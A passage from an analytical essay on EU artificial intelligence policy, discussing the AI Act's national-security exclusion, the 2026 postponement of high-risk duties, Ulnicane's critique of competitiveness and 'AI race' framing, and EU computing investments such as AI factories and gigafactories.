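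The exclusion has a good legal explanation. The EU treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Governments run the EU's common defence policy, mostly by unanimous decision, and the treaty does not let them use ordinary legislation for it. A law based on the single market could hardly regulate how an army chooses its targets. According to the Act's preamble, international law is also better suited to regulating lethal force. The Act does apply to a military system that a company also sells for civilian use.

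This explains why the Act does not bind armies, but it does not answer Ulnicane's point. She was writing about a consultation, and the Commission can ask the public about anything. The EU can also set conditions on what it funds. The 2021 regulation that set up the Defence Fund bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons that can strike humans without meaningful human control, although it allows funding for defences against them. This is in effect a red line on one of Metzinger's two subjects, but Ulnicane does not mention it. The rule limits only EU funding, so member states remain free to develop such weapons with their own money.

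The exclusion of national security affects civilians as well. In *The EU's AI Power Play*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni (2025) argues that it in effect lets governments use AI for mass surveillance at protests and borders. She attributes this and similar concessions mainly to a group of member states led by France, whereas Parliament had wanted to ban most remote biometric identification. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still limit such surveillance. But if Csernatoni is right about who pushed for the exclusion, neither of the two concepts Ulnicane uses explains it well, because governments were protecting their own freedom to act, which is neither a norm the EU would want to export nor a commercial interest. Ulnicane comes closest to this when she remarks that elements of a "military power Europe" are emerging.

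### Too little regulation or too much

Csernatoni published her paper in May 2025, six months before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, so she was not judging the delay itself. Her main example of deregulation was the Commission's decision earlier that year to withdraw the AI liability directive. This would have made it easier for victims to win compensation by letting courts presume, in some cases, that an AI system had caused the harm. Liability was the first thing that Parliament had asked for in 2017. (A revised directive on defective products now covers software, but Csernatoni argues that discrimination and purely financial losses still fall through the gaps.)

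Ulnicane warns that the EU could lose its credibility as a norm-setter and its influence over practice abroad if it loosens its rules. She also doubts that it would gain much, because European AI companies suffer more from a shortage of capital, a fragmented market and dependence on foreign infrastructure than from regulation.

Csernatoni's warning about lost influence applies to the 2026 delay under both accounts of European power. If the EU leads by example, as Manners argues, other governments have just watched it postpone the central part of its own law. If it leads through its market, a Californian maker of recruitment software does not yet need to redesign its product, because the rules start in December 2027. But Csernatoni predicts a loss of influence without measuring it, and nobody has yet shown that a government elsewhere dropped or weakened an AI law because of what the EU did.

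Raposo (2026), by contrast, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act regulates too much and places too many demands on high-risk systems in particular. She thinks the Omnibus should have fixed this, but finds its changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only delay the problem. She is right about the core of the Act, since makers of high-risk AI will face nearly the same requirements in 2027 as they would have in 2026. But she understates some of the other changes, such as the move of machinery to its own law and the extra months in which companies can put exempt systems on the market.

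The two scholars would change the Act in opposite directions, but neither thinks that easing the rules in this way deals with the real problem. The delay makes most sense if, as officials say, companies could not comply because the standards did not exist. If the standards are ready well before December 2027 and the duties start on time, the postponement will have been largely administrative. If lawmakers instead postpone the duties again even though the standards are in place, it will be much harder to deny that they are putting the costs to companies ahead of the protections they promised.

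## Global competition and the purpose of AI policy

The consultancy McKinsey wrote a report for the EU's heads of state and government, who met in Tallinn in September 2017 to discuss digital policy. It estimated that external investment in AI, from sources such as venture capital funds, was $3–4 billion in Europe in 2016, compared with $8–12 billion in Asia and $15–23 billion in North America. In October 2017 the European Council asked the Commission for a European approach to AI. Ulnicane finds that the 2018 strategy, the coordinated plan and the 2020 white paper later cited McKinsey's report.

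North America attracted between four and eight times as much money as Europe. The comparison with Asia is less alarming, since Asia has about six times Europe's population and so attracted less money per person. The figures were more than three years old when the Commission used them in the white paper.

Worry about falling behind in technology predates current AI policy. In a chapter for *Artificial intelligence labour and society* (2024), a book from the European Trade Union Institute, Ulnicane recalls that the European Community worried about a technology gap with the United States, while the Americans and British were concerned about Japan. Later the EU adopted the Lisbon Strategy, which aimed to make it the most competitive knowledge-based economy in the world. She judges that such initiatives have had limited success.

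In its 2018 AI strategy, the Commission warned that "European industry cannot miss the train". In the blog post *Artificial Intelligence for economic competitiveness and Grand Challenges?*, Ulnicane replied that it could take another one, and asked where it wanted to go in the first place. Her question is the stronger part of the reply. Whether European industry will get another chance depends on how AI markets develop, and latecomers may find that the first firms have already secured the customers.

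Fear of falling behind is also useful to people who want funding. At a Commission seminar in 2017, participants suggested a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, associations of AI researchers campaigned harder for public investment. *We Need a CERN for AI*, a study of their lobbying, sums up their message as "Boost it or Lose it". In 2025 the Commission named CERN as the inspiration for its largest AI computing sites. The researchers may well have been right that Europe needed more computing power, but they were also asking for something they would use themselves.

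### Countries are not companies

Ulnicane takes her main objection from the economist Paul Krugman, who called competitiveness "a dangerous obsession" in a 1994 essay. Krugman argued that countries do not compete as businesses do. A firm can go bankrupt if a rival takes its customers, but a country's competitors are also its customers and suppliers, so it can gain when they grow richer. If a company in California builds a model that finds tumours on scans, a hospital in Lisbon can buy it, and its patients benefit even though the profit goes abroad.

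Ulnicane grants that talk of competition helps raise money. She fears it will also lead governments to favour AI over other things they could fund, and that it will make international cooperation harder.

Krugman was writing about living standards, though, and he accepted that countries compete for status and power. Much of what worries EU officials about AI concerns power, such as whether a foreign government could cut off the Lisbon hospital's access or set conditions on it, and his argument does not address this.

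The EU has sent what Ulnicane calls "mixed messages" about the AI race. In one 2018 document, the Commission wrote that the issue was "not so much a question of winning or losing a race" as of using AI in line with European values. In another from the same year, it wanted Europe to become the world-leading region for cutting-edge, ethical and secure AI. Ulnicane notes that this second ambition resembles American policy, so the EU is not alone in wanting to spread its values through AI. A 2019 US executive order called for American leadership so that AI would evolve worldwide in line with "our Nation's values".

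The EU has had some influence on AI policy abroad. It helped develop the OECD's principles for trustworthy AI, which G20 ministers later endorsed. But the rest of the world also influences the EU. In the conference paper *EU-Global Interactions in AI Policies and Politics*, Ulnicane proposes to study influence in both directions.

### Growth or societal challenges

Ulnicane (2022), in *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges?*, examined what governments and others thought AI was for. She read 49 policy documents from the EU and the United States, dating from 2016 to 2018, by governments, international organisations, consultancies and think tanks. (Britain was still a member state, so several are British.)

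Ulnicane looked for two policy frames, which are ways of describing a problem that also suggest a remedy. In the economic growth frame, the problem is that a country may fall behind, the remedy is more research funding and skilled workers, and new technology is always good. In the societal challenges frame, the problem is something like disease or climate change, technology may help with it or make it worse, and one country's progress can benefit others.

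Both frames appear in the documents, often side by side. Some claims about growth were precise. A British parliamentary group, for example, cited an estimate that AI would add £140 billion to the UK economy by 2034. Claims about societal challenges were vaguer but made just as confidently. The Commission said AI was already helping to treat chronic diseases, reduce road deaths and fight climate change.

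Ulnicane objects that these passages present AI as a simple technical fix. Problems like climate change also have political and economic causes, which software cannot remove. A program may forecast electricity demand accurately, but somebody still has to pay for the wind farms and persuade local residents to accept them. A few of the documents recommended studying both the strengths and weaknesses of AI for such purposes.

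Ulnicane set out to study the controversy between the two frames but found no open controversy. Governments listed both aims without discussing whether they were compatible. Strategy papers in other fields also seldom dwell on what a government will have to give up. But the aims can conflict. A ministry with one grant to give may have to choose between the AI product most likely to sell and one for a disease that mainly affects people who cannot pay. If the strategy does not settle which aim comes first, officials will do so in the funding rules, which far fewer people read.

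Some scholars call the shift towards societal challenges a "normative turn" in technology policy. Ulnicane rejects the phrase because it implies that putting growth first was neutral, when that is also a choice about values. She is right, but her point complicates her own handbook chapter, where she counted investment as market power and contrasted it with norms. If growth is itself a value, then whether the EU puts values or the market first is partly a question of which values it puts first.

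Ulnicane found that most of the documents that discussed regulation presented it as a burden that could damage competitiveness. The Commission was an exception, presenting a solid ethical and legal framework as necessary for competing, in line with its argument that ethics could be a competitive advantage.

The study covers only two regions and ends four years before ChatGPT. Ulnicane looked mainly for what the documents had in common and did not count how many made each claim. She calls for research on Asia, Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, and on what governments did later.

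### The space race comparison

Politicians and journalists often compare AI to the space race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Ulnicane criticizes this comparison because it treats technology as a zero-sum game, puts pressure on governments to regulate less, and places high technology ahead of social needs.

The first fault is the one Krugman identified, but countries can face pressure to race even if none of them believes that AI is zero-sum. *Global, selective, or both?*, an article on international AI governance, describes a regulatory "race to the bottom" as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Every country would be better off if all kept their protections, yet each may be tempted to relax its own to help local firms. Cooperation, which Ulnicane also recommends, would prevent this.

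On the second fault, Ulnicane asks in her 2024 chapter whether the race is "a convenient tool for vested interests", who could use it to argue for less regulation in the EU. An example soon came from American politics, at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a statement made there that the way to beat China was to innovate faster and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

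In her study of purpose, Ulnicane addresses the third fault with a passage from David Collingridge's 1980 book on the social control of technology. Collingridge observed that engineers with enough money can be expected to get men to the moon, but that getting food to the poor is far from guaranteed to succeed, because it depends on people and their societies as well as on hardware. A government that wants a visible success will be drawn to projects like the moon landing.

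Verity Harding, DeepMind's first global head of policy, calls the idea of a zero-sum arms race "a self-fulfilling prophecy" in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. But she recommends the space race as a model because diplomacy turned that rivalry into a framework of rules. The superpowers signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, two years before the first Moon landing. Harding's example suggests that governments can compete and agree on limits at the same time, a more hopeful view than Ulnicane's.

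*Governance fix?* (Ulnicane, 2024) examines whether the first international initiatives on generative AI discussed its purpose. It covers the G7's Hiroshima process, OECD reports and the UK's AI Safety Summit. Ulnicane found that they mostly concerned managing risks and largely neglected what the technology was for. They also gave the public little say in decisions about a technology it was using widely. She calls this a "governance fix", a quick solution by experts that resembles the technical fix. The criticism is a little unfair to the UK summit, which was intended to be about safety. Governments are more likely to reveal what they want AI for when they decide what to fund.

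### What the EU funds, and why

In February 2025 von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. Two months later, the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) committed the EU to becoming "a global leader" in AI, and the Commission wrote that the race for leadership was "far from over". Most of the concrete commitments concern computing power.

| Scheme | What it would pay for | Money | Main stated purpose |
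|---|---|---|---|
| AI factories | At least 19 centres, many with AI supercomputers | About €10 billion for 2021–2027, including other supercomputing | Computing for start-ups, industry, researchers and public bodies |
| InvestAI (2025) | AI investment in general | €200 billion hoped for | Competitiveness |
| Gigafactories, as planned in 2025 | Up to five very large computing sites | €20 billion, within InvestAI | Training frontier models, strategic autonomy |
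| Gigafactories, as tendered in 2026 | Up to seven sites | €30 billion hoped for, a third of it public | Technological leadership, resilience, strategic autonomy |

The largest AI factories have up to 25,000 advanced processors. In 2025, the Commission described gigafactories that would have more than 100,000 and would train models on the way to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human capabilities across many tasks. The Commission considered such sites essential for Europe to compete. It also hoped they would host "moonshots", a term from the space race, in areas like healthcare and biotechnology.

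The societal challenges frame is still present. The plan promises better public services, and some computing time can go directly to projects such as Destination Earth, a digital model of the planet for studying climate and natural disasters. But the general rules for access to the AI factories set priorities by type of user, mainly favouring start-ups and small companies, rather than by type of problem. PISM's *A Br(AI)ghter Future for the EU?* (2026) reports an analysis by the think tank Interface, which found that nine of the first thirteen AI factories were each aiming at five or more sectors.

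The Commission has improved on the documents Ulnicane studied in one respect, by acknowledging that new data centres may affect other electricity users and efforts to cut emissions, and promising a roadmap to address this. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) objects that the plan still does not explain whether clean power can grow fast enough.

The call for gigafactories opened on 30 July 2026, three days after the law postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties entered into force. The timing may be a coincidence, but the EU was by then treating part of its regulation as a burden to postpone while it sought money for computing. The Commission's earlier claim that rules were a competitive strength had become harder to defend.

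Much of the money is uncertain. According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match, and any more funding depends on the EU's next long-term budget. The processors will come from abroad, as the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm (european.cloud, 2026).

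Governments will receive computing time at the gigafactories in return for public money. In the conference paper *Beyond the regulatory state?*, Ulnicane points out that a state can be a leading user of a technology as well as its regulator. Governments could reserve their computing time for medical or climate research, which would do more to address societal challenges than discussing them again in a strategy.

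### Should the EU compete?

The EU relies on other countries for over 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website. This dependence gives suppliers leverage. According to PISM, the United States adopted a policy in July 2025 of exporting complete AI packages through individual negotiations, and access could depend on regulatory concessions. PISM also reports that the US government does not want the EU to enforce its rules against American companies.

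This is the best reply to Ulnicane, because it does not depend on growth mattering more than rights. If Europe could not do without American models, it might have to choose between keeping access to them and enforcing the AI Act. It would then need some industrial capacity to have an independent policy on values at all. Csernatoni argues along these lines in her Carnegie paper. She wants strict rules together with an aggressive industrial policy, and thinks the EU cannot credibly maintain its regulatory model without one.

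The other argument is about lost growth. *Europe's AI Imperative* (2025) calls this a "now-or-never" moment and notes that Europe makes less than 10% of the world's semiconductors. According to the Commission, only 13.5% of EU companies had adopted AI by 2024. That is a good reason to help companies use AI, but a much weaker reason to train frontier models in Europe, since a machine-tool maker in Stuttgart can use a model that somebody else trained.

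Bruegel's *Europe’s artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026) relies on this distinction. The Brussels think tank argues that Europe would gain more from adopting AI than from developing it, and that a developer's nationality matters less than the rules it must follow. It says the United States has shaped the EU's strategy "by tricking it into becoming like them". PISM similarly finds that the EU plan "largely replicates the American model" and treats AI as an end in itself. This is a serious criticism because the EU itself defines human-centric AI as a means to human well-being.

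PISM's argument rests partly on doubts about whether larger models will keep improving, and progress in 2026 has weakened those doubts. Its points about money and energy don't depend on them. American AI companies attracted more than six times as much private capital as EU companies between 2013 and 2023. A more recent estimate that PISM cites has $97 billion going to the United States, $13.5 billion to Europe and $13.7 billion to Asia, though the figure for Asia leaves out Chinese state spending. The gap between the United States and Europe is about as wide as the one McKinsey reported for 2016. PISM adds that more data centres could increase Europe's need for American gas, in which case a plan meant to make Europe more autonomous would create a new dependence in place of the old one.

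The race may also enrich the companies that are already ahead. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, warns that without a clear vision of the public interest, European public money could mainly benefit the digital giants that dominate AI. For example, the money could be spent on American chips for "sovereign" computing sites.

Bruegel takes the danger of dependence seriously. It proposes limiting public investment in computing to what Europe needs to keep its economy running if foreign supply were disrupted, and it favours open-source AI. This would protect Europe from a complete cut-off at a lower cost than trying to match the United States. It would help less if a foreign government withheld only the newest models, because European firms would be left with older ones. How much that would hurt them depends on how long the leaders stay ahead.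 Bruegel expects rivals to catch up quickly and cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that reportedly trained its successful 2025 model partly on the output of OpenAI's models.
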